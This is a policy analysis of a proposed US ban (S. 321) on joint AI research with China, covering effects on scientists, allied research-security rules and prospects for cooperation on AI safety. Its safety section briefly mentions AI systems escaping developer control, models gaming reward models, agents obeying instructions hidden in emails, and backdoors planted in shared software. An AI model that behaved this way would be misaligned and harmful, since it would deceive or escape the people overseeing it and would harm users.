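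China's government may already be planning to manage with less foreign help. The Quincy Institute notes that the five-year plan for 2016 to 2020 had its own programme for international scientific cooperation, but the two plans since have no separate section on it. The institute warns against concluding that cooperation no longer matters to Beijing.

### What American scientists lost

American scientists with Chinese partners also did worse after 2018. Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*, studied the life sciences, where the National Institutes of Health (NIH) had begun investigating undisclosed foreign funding. They compared two groups: 35,140 scientists who had written papers with colleagues in China, and 78,086 who had worked only with scientists in other foreign countries. The first group's number of papers fell by about 2% relative to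 the second's, and citations to those papers fell by about 10%.

The scientists with Chinese partners had been more productive, averaging 5.9 papers a year against 3.0 for the other group. In interviews, some described losing grants and finding it harder to recruit Chinese students. Several said they had become less willing to start new projects with China. A decision not to start a project reduces the number of papers only years later, so the eventual loss may be larger than 10%.

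Some scientists protected themselves by changing their research topics. *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared 6,926 US-based scientists who had written at least three papers with Chinese colleagues with 13,685 similar scientists who had worked with colleagues in other countries. After 2018, those with Chinese ties received 17.5% less federal funding a year than the others. They also moved further from their usual topics, measured by whether their new papers cited the same journals as their old ones. Gang Chen, a professor at MIT, switched from semiconductors to fluid dynamics.

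Scientists with Chinese ties who changed subject received about as much federal money as comparable scientists without such ties, though their papers tended to attract fewer citations. But switching did not protect scientists of Asian descent or those early in their careers, and in sensitive fields, such as nanotechnology and digital hardware, those who switched lost more. By the end of 2021, about 8% of the scientists with Chinese ties had stopped publishing, compared with 5% of those without.

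When American scientists leave a topic they had studied with Chinese colleagues, which supporters of a halt might welcome, the United States loses experienced researchers in a field it wants to lead, while those colleagues in Beijing continue the work.

The losses also affected people who had no Chinese research partner. Flynn and colleagues found that ethnically Chinese scientists in the United States published 2 to 6% less after 2016 than similar scientists, and were 7% more likely to stop publishing. Prospective graduate students with Chinese names became 15% less likely to enter an American doctoral programme, and those who enrolled became 4% less likely to stay in the country afterwards. Many went to other English-speaking countries. For AI this may be the largest loss, because American laboratories employ so many Chinese graduates.

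Fear was probably a large part of the reason. In the survey behind *Caught in the Crossfire* (2022), a majority of scientists of Chinese origin said they felt the chilling effect of possible investigations. Computer science and engineering faculty were among the most likely to consider avoiding federal grants, and junior faculty were among the most likely to consider leaving the country. S. 321 is too vague to assure scientists with no partner in China that it doesn't apply to them. A clear ban could give that assurance, so it might frighten people less than unpredictable prosecutions did.

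China probably has more to lose overall than the United States. Aghion and colleagues found that the harm per affected researcher was similar in the two countries, but that about 50% more Chinese research was exposed to the crackdown. In 2018, about 146,000 Chinese researchers were working with Americans, compared with 99,000 Americans working with Chinese researchers. A typical joint paper also has more Chinese authors than American ones, so China's share of the lost work would be larger.

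CSET got a different result when it removed joint papers from the totals of the ten countries that publish the most: China's partners lost a larger share of their output than China did. This method is a form of whole counting, which makes the American loss look large when most of a paper's authors are Chinese. But an American laboratory that contributes one author to a paper with five Chinese authors also benefits from their work, which fractional counting doesn't count.

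### Are joint AI papers better because they are joint?

None of these studies of the crackdown examines AI separately. AlShebli and colleagues studied AI using papers from 2000 to 2021, and their results suggest that the United States might lose more from a halt than China would.

They compared joint papers with papers from the same year that had the same number of authors and the same institution for the last author, counting citations in the first two years after publication. Throughout the period, Chinese-led papers with American co-authors were cited more than those without. American-led papers gained nothing from Chinese co-authors in the first ten years, but gained clearly in the last five. The advantage was larger in AI than in any of the seven other areas of computer science they checked. Joint papers were also more likely to appear at the five leading AI conferences, whose reviewers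 don't see the authors' names.

However, selection could explain much of this. Working with someone overseas is inconvenient, so scientists may reserve it for their most promising ideas. Those who find foreign partners are probably also better than average for their institution. In either case, the joint paper would do well because of the idea or the people behind it, and a halt would do less harm than the citations suggest, since the same scientists could pursue the same idea at home.

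AlShebli and colleagues tried to control for this by comparing papers with the same last author, and the advantage remained. Joint papers are therefore unlikely to do better only because better professors write them. But the comparison doesn't control for the choice of project, because a professor can still take the best idea to the foreign partner and leave a routine one to a student in their own department.

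Joint papers may also get more citations because more people know the authors. The advantage remained when AlShebli and colleagues excluded citations from the lead author's own country. But an American-led paper could still get citations from its Chinese co-authors' colleagues, so this check only partly rules out that explanation.

China brought more citations to American-led AI papers than any other partner did, but the United States brought fewer to Chinese-led papers than India, South Korea, Australia, Britain and Canada did. AlShebli and colleagues say the United States may therefore have more to lose from a halt, because China would keep its best partners. They also say this needs more research, and the data end before the boom in large language models. If American allies joined the halt, China would lose most of those other partners too.

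### Could a halt make Chinese AI stronger?

China might respond to a halt by relying more on its own methods. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) looks for such a response to American chip controls. The paper counts forks, which are copies of a software project that programmers make to modify. Around major US policy announcements, weekly forks per project rose by 0.143 for language-model projects associated with China and by 0.012 for American ones. After the chip controls of October 2022, Chinese researchers also focused more on methods that need less computing power, such as model compression.

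Jin and colleagues present this as an association, and there are other explanations. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months after the October 2022 controls, which gave Chinese programmers a reason to take up language models regardless of the controls. China's government had been encouraging open-source software since at least 2015. Giving a model away is also a sensible way for a young company such as Moonshot to win customers from better-known rivals.

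In any case, the lesson may not apply to a research ban. A shortage of chips forces engineers to use fewer, but losing American co-authors creates no such pressure. A halt would probably push China towards self-reliance less directly, through funding and politics.

But the United States has benefited from China's open models. Jin and colleagues found that American and Chinese researchers use them at broadly similar rates. The models are almost absent from American patents, but that may only be because company lawyers prefer not to mention them. Losing access to them under S. 321's import ban would add to what a halt would take from the United States.

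### How much lead would a halt buy?

Suppose that both countries normally make one month's progress each month. A halt cuts China's pace by a fraction f and America's by a fraction g. After T months, China has made (1 − f) × T months of progress and the United States (1 − g) × T, so the American lead has grown by

ΔL = (f − g) × T

If f is 10%, g is 4% and T is 24 months, the lead grows by 0.06 × 24, or about 1.4 months of progress at the old pace.

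However long a halt lasted, it would widen the American lead only if it slowed China by a larger percentage than the United States. If it slowed the United States by 4%, for example, the lead would shrink if China slowed by less than 4%. A halt that slowed both countries by 15% would leave the lead unchanged and delay whatever benefits AI research brings.

The table varies the inputs. Three of its rows use the extrapolations from Aghion and colleagues and set the American loss at two thirds of China's, in line with their finding that China had 50% more research at stake. The row for Flynn and colleagues assumes no Chinese loss. It applies 4%, the middle of their range for ethnically Chinese scientists in the United States, to the roughly 35% of researchers at American AI institutions who are Chinese.

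| Assumption | China's loss (f) | America's loss (g) | Change in the US lead after 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative case | 10% | 4% | +1.4 months |
| Aghion and colleagues, publications | 8.9% | 5.9% | +0.7 months |
| Aghion and colleagues, citations | 13.6% | 9.1% | +1.1 months |
| Aghion and colleagues, top-journal papers | 28% | 18.7% | +2.2 months |
| Flynn and colleagues | 0% | 1.4% | −0.3 months |
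| A case that favours supporters | 20% | 4% | +3.8 months |

The last row assumes that a halt would hurt China five times as much as the United States, and none of the studies of the crackdown found anything close to that. If AlShebli and colleagues are right that the United States has more to lose in AI, g could be larger than f, in which case the lead would shrink.

All these rows probably overstate the change, because they treat a percentage loss in papers or citations as an equal loss in the pace of AI progress. Much of the progress at the frontier comes from more chips and from research inside companies, which a ban on joint papers would barely affect. If half of all progress comes from these sources, both losses halve, and the 1.4 months becomes 0.7.

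The calculation also assumes that the losses stay constant. China's could shrink as its scientists find new partners, though Aghion and colleagues saw no sign of recovery by the end of their data. The American loss could grow, because a student who chooses Toronto over Stanford this year would have been an experienced engineer in the United States by 2032. But if AI systems increasingly speed up AI research, a small early advantage could compound, and the calculation would understate what a halt achieves.

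### How large is the lead now?

Epoch AI, a research group, tracks the gap between American and Chinese models with an index that combines results from many tests. It found that every frontier model since 2023 had come from the United States, and that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14.

Other estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones, which is a fair stand-in because many of the best open models are Chinese. Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months, and earlier estimated three. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 tests and finds a gap of four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private ones. The private tests are probably the better guide, because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen.

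Stanford's 2026 AI Index described the gap between the two countries as "effectively closed", according to Business Today (2026). In March, the best American model's score was ahead by 2.7%, but a small difference in score can still take months to make up.

Part of the disagreement comes from how analysts count the months. scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, points out that companies release models in jumps. Suppose an American model scores 140 in January, another scores 150 in July, and a Chinese model scores 145 in October. An analyst who counts from the January model, which the Chinese model has beaten, gets a gap of nine months, while one who counts from the July model, which it hasn't beaten, gets three. scaling01 prefers to draw a smooth line through the American scores, which reaches 145 in April and makes the gap six months.

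Epoch AI's own figures show the same problem. It reports an average gap of eight index points between open and closed models since January. At the frontier's recent rate of progress, which Epoch AI estimates at 14 points a year, gaining eight points would take nearly seven months rather than four.

At that rate, the 1.4 months in the illustrative case equals about 1.7 points, roughly a fifth of the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Adding 1.4 months would lengthen a seven-month lead by a fifth and a four-month lead by about a third. To double a seven-month lead in two years, a halt would have to slow China by 29 percentage points more than it slowed the United States.

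The gap has also changed by as much as ten months since 2023 without any halt, so an extra six weeks would be hard to detect. The six weeks would do little for safety, because a company that wanted six months for testing would gain only about a quarter of that after two years of the halt.

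## What would allies have to give up, and would they join?

The China Initiative was an American policy, so Chinese scientists who lost American partners could still look for new ones in allied countries such as Britain, Germany or Japan. Estimates based on it therefore reflect a halt that American allies don't join. China would lose more if the allies joined, but the allies would have to give up their own Chinese partners to protect American companies' lead.

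### How a halt would leak

American scientists take part in just over a quarter of China's international collaborations in critical technologies, according to ASPI. If only the United States halted cooperation, the rest would remain, and American know-how could still reach China indirectly.

A secret that many groups share is hard to keep unless nearly all of them cooperate. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 20 research groups in allied countries learn an unpublished training method from American colleagues, and each has a 5% chance of passing it to a Chinese partner within a year. If the groups act independently, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If half the groups are in countries that join the halt, and those groups pass on nothing, the chance falls only to 40%.

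People can take the same route. The Henry Jackson Society, a British think tank that takes a hard line on China, found hundreds of researchers with ties to military-linked Chinese universities working at British universities on subjects relevant to weapons of mass destruction. The United States would bar them from almost all postgraduate study. The society did not accuse them of wrongdoing. Its finding shows that Britain and the United States screen researchers differently, but not that secrets reached China.

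Washington could try to persuade its allies to adopt the same ban, but their parliaments might refuse. It could instead restrict what allies receive, so that they have less to pass on. It wouldn't need their consent for this, but it would have to place much the same restrictions on British scientists, for example, as on Chinese ones.

### Which way allied research leans

How much an ally would give up by joining depends on how closely its scientists work with China. Gallo and colleagues used random networks to show that American and Chinese AI research had become more separate, and they applied the same test to other countries.

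For each pair of countries, the yearly scores for joint papers and for citations trace a path from 2000 to 2021. The researchers smoothed each path, rescaled it so that only its shape mattered, and used a clustering algorithm to sort the paths into four types. A pair of countries is "converging" if both scores rise and "diverging" if both fall. The other two types mainly reflect changes in citations. The table shows the direction of change for some of the 30 countries with the most AI papers.

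| Direction of AI research, 2000 to 2021 | Countries |
|---|---|
| Towards the United States, away from China | Britain, Germany |
| Towards both | France, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan, Israel |
| Towards China, away from the United States | India, Poland, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan |
| Towards China, with no clear trend regarding the United States | Australia, Brazil, Russia, Spain and others |

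The table shows how each country's ties changed, so a country that moved away from the United States may still work closely with it. India moved away but still wrote significantly more papers with American scientists than the random networks predicted. From 2017 to 2021 the United States had unusually strong ties with 46 countries and China with only 17. Some of the placings also depend on the method. When Gallo and colleagues changed it slightly, Australia was converging with both powers. The data end before the European Union closed most of its research programme to China.

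On these figures, Britain and Germany would be the easiest allies to recruit. They would still give up a lot of joint research, because China is the strongest AI research partner of both Britain and the European Union, according to Digital Science. These findings are compatible because China publishes so much that it can be a country's largest partner even when the two collaborate less than expected from how much each publishes.

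South Korea and Taiwan, both essential to the supply of AI chips, would have more to give up. Taiwan's place in the table is surprising, since no government has more reason to fear the Chinese army. Taiwanese scientists evidently don't choose their research partners according to their government's defence policy.

### What allied rules already cover

None of the main allied rules amounts to a full halt on AI research with China, but all of them restrict some of it.

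The European Union mostly restricts funding. In 2023 it barred Chinese organisations from innovation projects, which develop nearly finished products, in Horizon Europe, its €93.5 billion research programme. In 2026 it also closed most of the programme's earlier-stage research to them, including everything on health, digital technology and civil security, according to Science|Business' *Here’s how EU research participation rules are changing, starting this year* (2026). The European Commission's reason was that Chinese state policy encourages "undesired" transfers of European intellectual property.

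Chinese organisations remain eligible for parts of the programme, such as some research on climate and food. UKRO's *Summary of EC Webinar on Novelties in the Implementation Strategy* says the Commission can also exclude Chinese-controlled companies based in Europe from certain projects on critical technologies. The Next Web (2026) reports that Chinese organisations can still take part as "associated partners", typically at their own expense. Presumably this applies only to the topics that remain open.

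The European Commission has kept Russian organisations out of new EU-funded projects since 2022. Because its restrictions are eligibility rules, there is no refusal rate to report. The rules don't cover national grants, so a professor in Munich can still use a German grant to write an AI paper with researchers at Tsinghua.

Britain screens many foreign postgraduates and university researchers through its Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS), which requires them to get clearance from the Foreign Office. The scheme aims to stop the spread of knowledge useful for advanced weapons, and the *Immigration Rules Appendix ATAS* lists AI among the subjects that require clearance for a research degree. The exemption covers citizens of 38 countries, including the US, Japan and all EU members, but not China or Russia.

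The scheme has some large gaps. A taught master's degree in AI needs no clearance. The Foreign Office's guidance, *Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS)*, also exempts university researchers on a Global Talent visa, which is reserved for especially accomplished or promising people. The scheme covers employers only if they also hold a licence to sponsor students, so a Chinese engineer could presumably join Google DeepMind in London, which does some of Britain's most advanced AI research, without an ATAS check.

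The Foreign Office told Times Higher Education that it rejected about 3% of applications in 2024 (*‘Serious failings’ in UK security checks on researchers*, 2026). With 35,000 to 40,000 applications a year, that is roughly 1,000 refusals. The rate for Chinese applicants could be very different, but the government said in a parliamentary answer that it won't publish it for national security reasons (Parallel Parliament).

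Since May 2024, Canadian federal agencies have refused to fund university research that aims to advance a listed sensitive technology if anyone on the team is affiliated with, or receives support from, a listed institution. The technologies include AI (Public Safety Canada's *Evaluation of the Funding to Build Canada’s Research Security Capacity*), and the institutions are in China, Iran and Russia (Academica's *Canada releases list of foreign organizations banned from federally-funded research partnerships*). A researcher with ties to a listed Chinese university can still get a grant to study something not on the technology list.

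The rule was too new for the Government of Canada's *Annual Report on the Implementation of Research Security Policies* to include any results, but the report covers Canada's older screening of grants, mostly for projects with private companies. Security officials blocked 32 of 1,739 applications between July 2021 and March 2023, and four of 1,140 in the following year. Applicants may have learned to avoid risky partners, since more of them identified their project's risks correctly in the second period.

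Australia's Defence Trade Controls Amendment Act 2024 made it an offence to supply controlled military or dual-use technology to many foreigners inside Australia without a permit, much like the American rule on deemed exports. It also restricts passing on technology that came from Australia. The maximum penalty is ten years in prison. The law exempts citizens of about 25 friendly countries and, for dual-use technology, fundamental research. An academic in Melbourne who plans to publish a new training method can therefore still discuss it with a Chinese student. The penalties took effect only in March 2025, so there is little record of how often officials refuse permits.

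Japan asks about foreign influence rather than nationality. Its trade ministry, METI, decided in 2021 that passing controlled technology to a resident of Japan may need a licence if that person is under strong foreign influence. METI's *Request for Your Cooperation for Compliance with the Regulations* (2021) describes three categories:

- People under contract to a foreign government, company or university, such as a Japanese professor with a second job in Beijing.
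- People who depend financially on a foreign government, such as a student on a Chinese state scholarship.
- People who act in Japan on a foreign government's instructions.

A Chinese student who lives in Japan, pays their own fees and takes no instructions from Beijing falls outside all three. METI's guidance does not include figures on refusals. Like the Australian law, the Japanese rule applies only to technology already on a control list, which excludes most published AI research.

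| Ally | What it restricts | What triggers the rule | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Participation in Horizon Europe | Where an organisation is based, or who controls it | No case-by-case decisions to count |
| Britain | Research degrees and university research jobs in listed subjects | Nationality | About 3% in 2024 |
| Canada | Federal grants in listed fields | Ties to a named institution | 0.4% in 2023-24 under the older partnership rules |
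| Australia | Controlled technology | Nationality or destination | Too recent to judge |
| Japan | Controlled technology | Foreign employment, money or instructions | Not known |

### A project in Edinburgh, Stanford and Beijing

Suppose professors at Edinburgh and Stanford want to find a cheaper way to train language models. Edinburgh offers a Chinese student a doctoral place on the project, and a professor at Peking University will be a co-author.

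The student needs an ATAS certificate before applying for a visa. The certificate application must describe the project and list the student's employment history, publications, source of funding and two referees. If the Foreign Office refuses, the student must wait 90 days to reapply for the same research at the same university. The student also needs a new certificate if the research proposal or main supervisor changes later, which is awkward in AI because the training method a doctorate focuses on can easily change partway through.

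The co-author in Beijing needs no British clearance to work on the paper from home, and the professors probably need no export licence. The American exemption for fundamental research would cover them. Britain's narrower exemption covers only basic scientific research, so it might not protect a project with a practical aim such as cutting costs. But the project would need that exemption only if the British government controlled the technology, and it doesn't control most training methods.

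The American professor at Stanford may have to disclose foreign ties and take research security training to receive federal funding, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research Security Policies*. AAU notes that Congress has also barred the Pentagon from funding universities that carry out fundamental research with institutions on the 1286 list. If the co-author moved to a listed university, one paper could put far more of Stanford's funding at risk than the project was worth.

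S. 321 would make a Stanford professor drop a co-author at any Chinese university. A professor at Edinburgh who had worked with both the Stanford professor and a co-author in Beijing could continue with each in separate projects. Stanford's lawyers would probably want a written promise that nothing from the American project would reach Beijing. Edinburgh could keep the files separate, but its professor would still remember what had worked at Stanford when advising the team in Beijing.

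The table compares the current rules with three ways of tightening them. In the last row, the United States requires a licence for every foreigner, as it did for two of Anthropic's models in June 2026.

| Rule | Chinese student in Edinburgh | Co-author in Beijing | British professor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current rules | Needs British clearance | Can work with both professors | Can work with everyone |
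| S. 321, United States only | Can work with the American unless also employed by a Chinese institution | Loses the American but keeps the Briton | Can work with everyone, in separate projects |
| The same ban in Britain | As above | Loses both | Has to drop the co-author |
| American licence for every foreigner | Needs a licence to see American material | Needs a licence | Needs a licence |

If Britain and the United States both banned research cooperation with China, a project with British, American and Beijing co-authors would lose the one in Beijing, but the British and Americans could keep working together. Requiring a licence for every foreign researcher would damage the British-American work too, even on a project with no co-author in Beijing.

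### Checks, delays and duplicated work

Mixed teams already face incompatible tests. American export rules treat a researcher who was born in China and is now a Canadian citizen as Canadian. Britain's ATAS exempts the same researcher if they hold a Canadian passport and a visa linked to it. In Japan, the answer would depend on who pays them. A team working in all three countries has to apply all three tests, and a university that gets one wrong may break the law.

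Security checks take staff and time. The University of Calgary's *2024-25 Research Security Performance Objectives Report* records background reports on 852 organisations in one year. In 2023-24, Canada's main science funding agency met its deadline for 74% of partnership grants that needed no national security review, but for only 14% of those that did. The gap is partly because the deadline did not allow for the review, which takes about ten weeks.

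Delays are uncommon in Britain but can be serious. Parallel Parliament's *Academic Technology Approval Scheme* (2025), a government answer to an MP, shows that 670 of 33,945 ATAS applications (about 2%) took more than 30 working days in the first ten and a half months of 2025. But a project often needs several people. If five applicants each have a 2% chance of delay and a 3% chance of refusal, and the decisions are independent, the chance of at least one delay is 10% and the chance of at least one refusal is 14%.

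Wendy Chamberlain, the MP for the University of St Andrews, told a Commons debate in January 2026 that some people had waited up to six months for clearance. She said large companies had withdrawn from university projects because they could not wait any longer (Parallel Parliament, 2026). About a tenth of the St Andrews students who needed clearance had their start dates disrupted, well above the national rate of late decisions. Decisions that meet the official target can still arrive after term has begun.

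Licences for controlled technology would add further delays. Britain decided 53% of export licence applications in its older system within 20 working days in the second quarter of 2025, and 69% within 60 days, according to Global Sanctions' *UK publishes strategic export control licensing statistics for Q2 2025* (2025). Most of these applications did not involve universities. But if joint AI research needed similar licences, nearly a third of projects might wait more than two months to share their first results, and another laboratory could publish the same results first.

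Allies would also lose what Chinese partners contribute. Caixin Global's *EU Shuts China Out of Science Projects* (2026), a Chinese commentary, argues that the EU's new rules will hurt Europe because it is weak at turning research into companies, while China leads in AI patents and manufacturing. It adds that earlier exclusions spurred China to build its own satellite navigation system and space station. The point about companies is fair. The satellite navigation example is less convincing, because China began that programme in the 1990s, years before it joined Europe's rival project and then fell out with its partners.

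### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

The United States has cut off a close ally's scientists before. In August 1943, Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill agreed in Quebec to pool their countries' work on the atomic bomb. British physicists then joined the American laboratory at Los Alamos. In September 1944, the two leaders secretly agreed to continue full collaboration after the war.

Congress ended most atomic cooperation with Britain through the Atomic Energy Act of August 1946, also called the McMahon Act after the senator who sponsored it. The act created a category of secret information called "restricted data" and made sharing it without authority a crime. It also barred exchanges with other countries on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress was satisfied with international safeguards, and it made no exception for Britain. Few members of Congress knew about the wartime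 agreements, and McMahon reportedly told Churchill later that he would not have pressed for the act if he had known.

Britain decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb. It had to repeat a lot of American work, including building reactors to make plutonium, and tested the bomb off the coast of Australia in October 1952. After Britain tested hydrogen bombs in 1957, Congress amended the act. In July 1958 the two governments signed an agreement that restored cooperation on nuclear weapons after a break of almost 12 years.

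The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, three years before Britain. It had help from Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, who began passing secrets to Soviet agents during the war, before the act could have stopped him. Fuchs reached Los Alamos through Britain, which had cleared him, so defenders of the act can argue that his case shows the danger of sharing secrets with allies. But better vetting would have dealt with that danger with much less harm than cutting off every British scientist.

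A similar break over AI would probably be worse for the United States, because a British laboratory that lost access to American models today could download a Chinese one within hours. Britain could not have turned to Moscow for a bomb in 1946.

### The AUKUS exemptions

AUKUS, the security partnership that Australia, Britain and the United States announced in September 2021, offers one way to avoid such a break. It began as a plan to supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines and also covers joint work on military technology, including AI. American export rules immediately hindered the partnership, because an engineer in Australia could need a licence to see a drawing from the United States.

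Congress offered Australia and the UK an exemption from US licence requirements for military technology if their own export controls were comparable to America's. Australia passed its 2024 law largely to meet this condition. The US Commerce Department dropped most of its licence requirements for dual-use exports to both countries in April 2024, and the State Department's exemption for military technology took effect that September. Australia expected its own matching exemption to eliminate about 900 permits a year.

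The exemption for military technology covers only approved organisations, and technologies on an excluded list still need licences. It also wouldn't help a Chinese doctoral student, because stricter controls on such people were one of the conditions for the exemption.

Washington could offer allies the same bargain on AI, letting their scientists work with American ones without licences if they adopt its ban on research with China. Allies would find this more attractive than a ban alone. But a British machine-learning professor can already work with an American without a licence in most cases, so the United States would have little to offer academics unless it first took some of that freedom away. It could offer companies and governments more, such as guaranteed access to the strongest American models.

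### What the June order did to trust

In June 2026, allies learned that their access to American AI was not guaranteed. The Commerce Department's order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 applied to all foreigners, and Sir Keir Starmer's government spent the following weekend asking the White House to restore British access. A source close to President Trump said there was "zero chance" of an exemption (Stan (2026), *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption*). In the New Statesman, Key (2026) asked whether Britain was ready to be "cut out of the latest technology" (*What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain*).

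The dispute reached the G7 summit in France a few days later. The European Union said the order showed that the bloc needed "technological sovereignty", and Canada's prime minister said it showed the risk of relying on a few powerful American companies, according to Semafor's *White House’s Anthropic block set to dominate G7*. Both were already promoting home-grown technology, so although the order caused them a problem, it also supported their case.

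When Washington first relaxed the order, Anthropic said it could provide Mythos 5 to American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure, Mayer Brown reports. Washington did not give allied governments priority, and most allied users had to wait until the order ended. A hospital or bank in Toronto now has to plan for the possibility of another such wait.

Resentful allies still lack an alternative, though. Semafor put the likely valuation of Mistral, the leading French AI company, at about $23 billion, roughly a fortieth of Anthropic's. A government that depends this heavily on American companies has good reason to want independence, but also to do what Washington asks in the meantime.

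### Would they join?

The best argument for joining is continued access to research with the United States and Europe. A Japanese trade official said in 2022 that Japan wanted other countries to trust its universities' controls so that "joint research with the United States or Europe can continue", according to *With eye on China and US ties, Japan's universities to screen foreigners*. Japan's education ministry (MEXT, 2024) likewise treats research security as a foundation for working with other countries. Most allied governments would choose American partners over Chinese ones if they had to pick.

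Many allies also have their own reasons to be careful, such as the European Union's worry about its intellectual property. An ally that joins early can influence the rules. The University of Regina's *Research Security Weekly Update* reports that several allied countries are looking to Canada's lists as a model, and Public Safety Canada says the United States in particular is learning from its work.

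But governments have adopted these measures because they are limited. A Canadian university can obey its country's rule and still work with most Chinese institutions. Even so, UBC's *2025 Research Security Conference Final Report* says the rules have affected how researchers see collaboration and how well universities recruit and keep international students. A full halt would affect far more people. In Germany it would probably also face a court challenge, because the constitution protects freedom of research.

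Each ally also has a reason to let others go first. If Germany banned joint AI research with China and France did not, Chinese laboratories looking for European partners would work with French scientists instead, and Germany's sacrifice would do little to slow China. Gallo and colleagues warn that American success depends on not losing countries that have close ties with both the United States and China. Forcing those countries to choose could push some of them towards China, and Singapore and South Korea were already moving that way.

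Most allies would therefore probably agree to longer lists of prohibited institutions and stricter conditions on grants, but not to a criminal ban like S. 321. Britain might go further in exchange for a binding promise of access to American models. The promise would have to be in a treaty or a statute, because the Commerce Secretary could cancel anything weaker by letter. AUKUS took three years from its announcement to its main licence exemption, even though it involved only two allies and neither had to give up its largest research partner in AI.

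## Could joint work on AI safety continue?

Governments that cut most research ties with China might still want to work with it on AI safety, because an AI system that escapes its developer's control in one country can cause harm in another. S. 321 makes no exception for such work. Congress could add one, but much of the research that makes AI models safer also makes them more capable, so an exception could share with China some of the knowledge that supporters of a halt want to protect.

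### Why safety is hard to separate

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) shows the problem. People choose the better of two answers from a model. A second model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the first model to give answers that the second one rates highly. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an early version in 2017, partly to make AI systems do what people want when the goal is hard to write down. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained with RLHF to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. Later that year the method helped turn an erratic text generator into ChatGPT.

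An exception for safety research would presumably have covered reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in 2021. Chinese laboratories could already read about the method, but an American co-author could have passed on tacit knowledge, such as how to notice that a model has learned to get high scores from the reward model instead of answering well.

Safety work can also help a company sell a model it already has. A bank won't let an AI agent handle customers' accounts if the agent obeys instructions that a fraudster has hidden in an email. Fixing this is safety research, and it also helps the company win the bank's business. A team that wanted to keep doing this kind of work with Chinese partners could call it safety research, which would be true but would leave out its commercial value.

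### Which work could rivals share?

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, look for kinds of safety research that carry less of this risk. They consider four ways in which a joint project could go wrong:

- It could advance what the best AI systems anywhere can do, including dangerous things.
- It could help a rival catch up with the country that is ahead.
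- It could reveal secrets about something other than AI, such as weak points in a power grid.
- It could give a partner the chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

Bucknall and colleagues then apply these criteria to four areas. Verification mechanisms are ways to check a claim about an AI system or the computers behind it. Protocols are agreed procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident. Infrastructure means shared computers and software, and evaluations are tests of what a model can do. They judge that cooperation is easier on verification and protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations, but they don't advise against the harder two.

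Protocols are well suited to joint work because they mostly consist of what both sides already know. The main danger is that governments and companies can use international standards to favour their own products. Infrastructure is less suitable because a computing cluster that runs safety experiments can also train other models.

These ratings are based on technical argument rather than on measurements of what leaked from real projects. They also don't account for the benefits of cooperation, so work in a low-risk area might still not be worth the effort.

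China is the main foreign partner of American AI safety researchers. It overtook Britain in 2017 and stayed first in the following years, according to Bucknall and colleagues, whose count leaves out the incomplete data for 2023 and 2024. A halt would end the largest of these foreign partnerships, but most American safety research has no foreign co-author and would be unaffected.

### An easier case: measuring computing power

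Suppose American and Chinese scientists want a reliable way to show how much computing power a developer used to train a model. The amount is roughly

C = N × p × u × t

Here N is the number of chips, p is the maximum number of operations each can perform per second, u is the share of that maximum the training run achieves, and t is the time in seconds. If 10,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second run at 40% of that rate for 30 days, they perform about 10²⁵ operations. A developer might claim that only half of those operations went to training because the chips spent half the month answering customers' questions. The scientists would need a way to test that claim without seeing the model.

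Counting operations doesn't teach anyone to use them better, so this project would do little for AI progress or for China's position. The bigger worry is secrets, because an inspector in a data centre might also learn how the operator connects its chips and guards the building. Even u is valuable information, since keeping thousands of chips busy is difficult engineering.

The Open Skies Treaty dealt with a similar problem by letting countries fly over each other's territory only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. A meter that reported only C might work similarly for a data centre, but a dishonest partner could still build in a flaw that made it undercount. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools openly and paying outsiders to find flaws, which would probably work better for software than for chips.

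### A harder case: testing a model's hacking skills

If the same scientists instead tested whether a model could break into a power company's network, the risks would be much greater. Testers try to draw out a model's best performance, which is called elicitation. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" improved results on many tasks, and developers have since built this technique into some reasoning models. A new technique could help a Chinese laboratory get more out of a weaker model, and a good test would give its engineers a target to train towards.

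A realistic test would also need details of how real networks fail, which neither government would want to share. And the testers might require privileged access to the model, which a partner could abuse.

The ranking is right in these two cases, but the subject of a project can matter more than its area. Testing whether chatbots give false medical advice in Chinese and English would be evaluation, but it would reveal little of use to an army, and each side would be better at judging answers in its own language. Designing a tamper-proof chip would be verification, but the Americans might have to explain how their most advanced chips work. An exception for all verification and no evaluation would wrongly allow the chip project and block the chatbot tests. Officials would do better to apply the four criteria to each project, if an agency had the technical staff to do it.

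### What the two governments have agreed

Official contact on AI has grown while Congress has debated cutting research ties. American and Chinese officials held talks in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

The Trump administration and Beijing agreed in May 2026 to hold talks on AI. Global Times, a Chinese state media outlet, reports in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) that the first session took place at trade negotiations in the United States in September. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng led it, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* by the Taiwanese outlet UDN.

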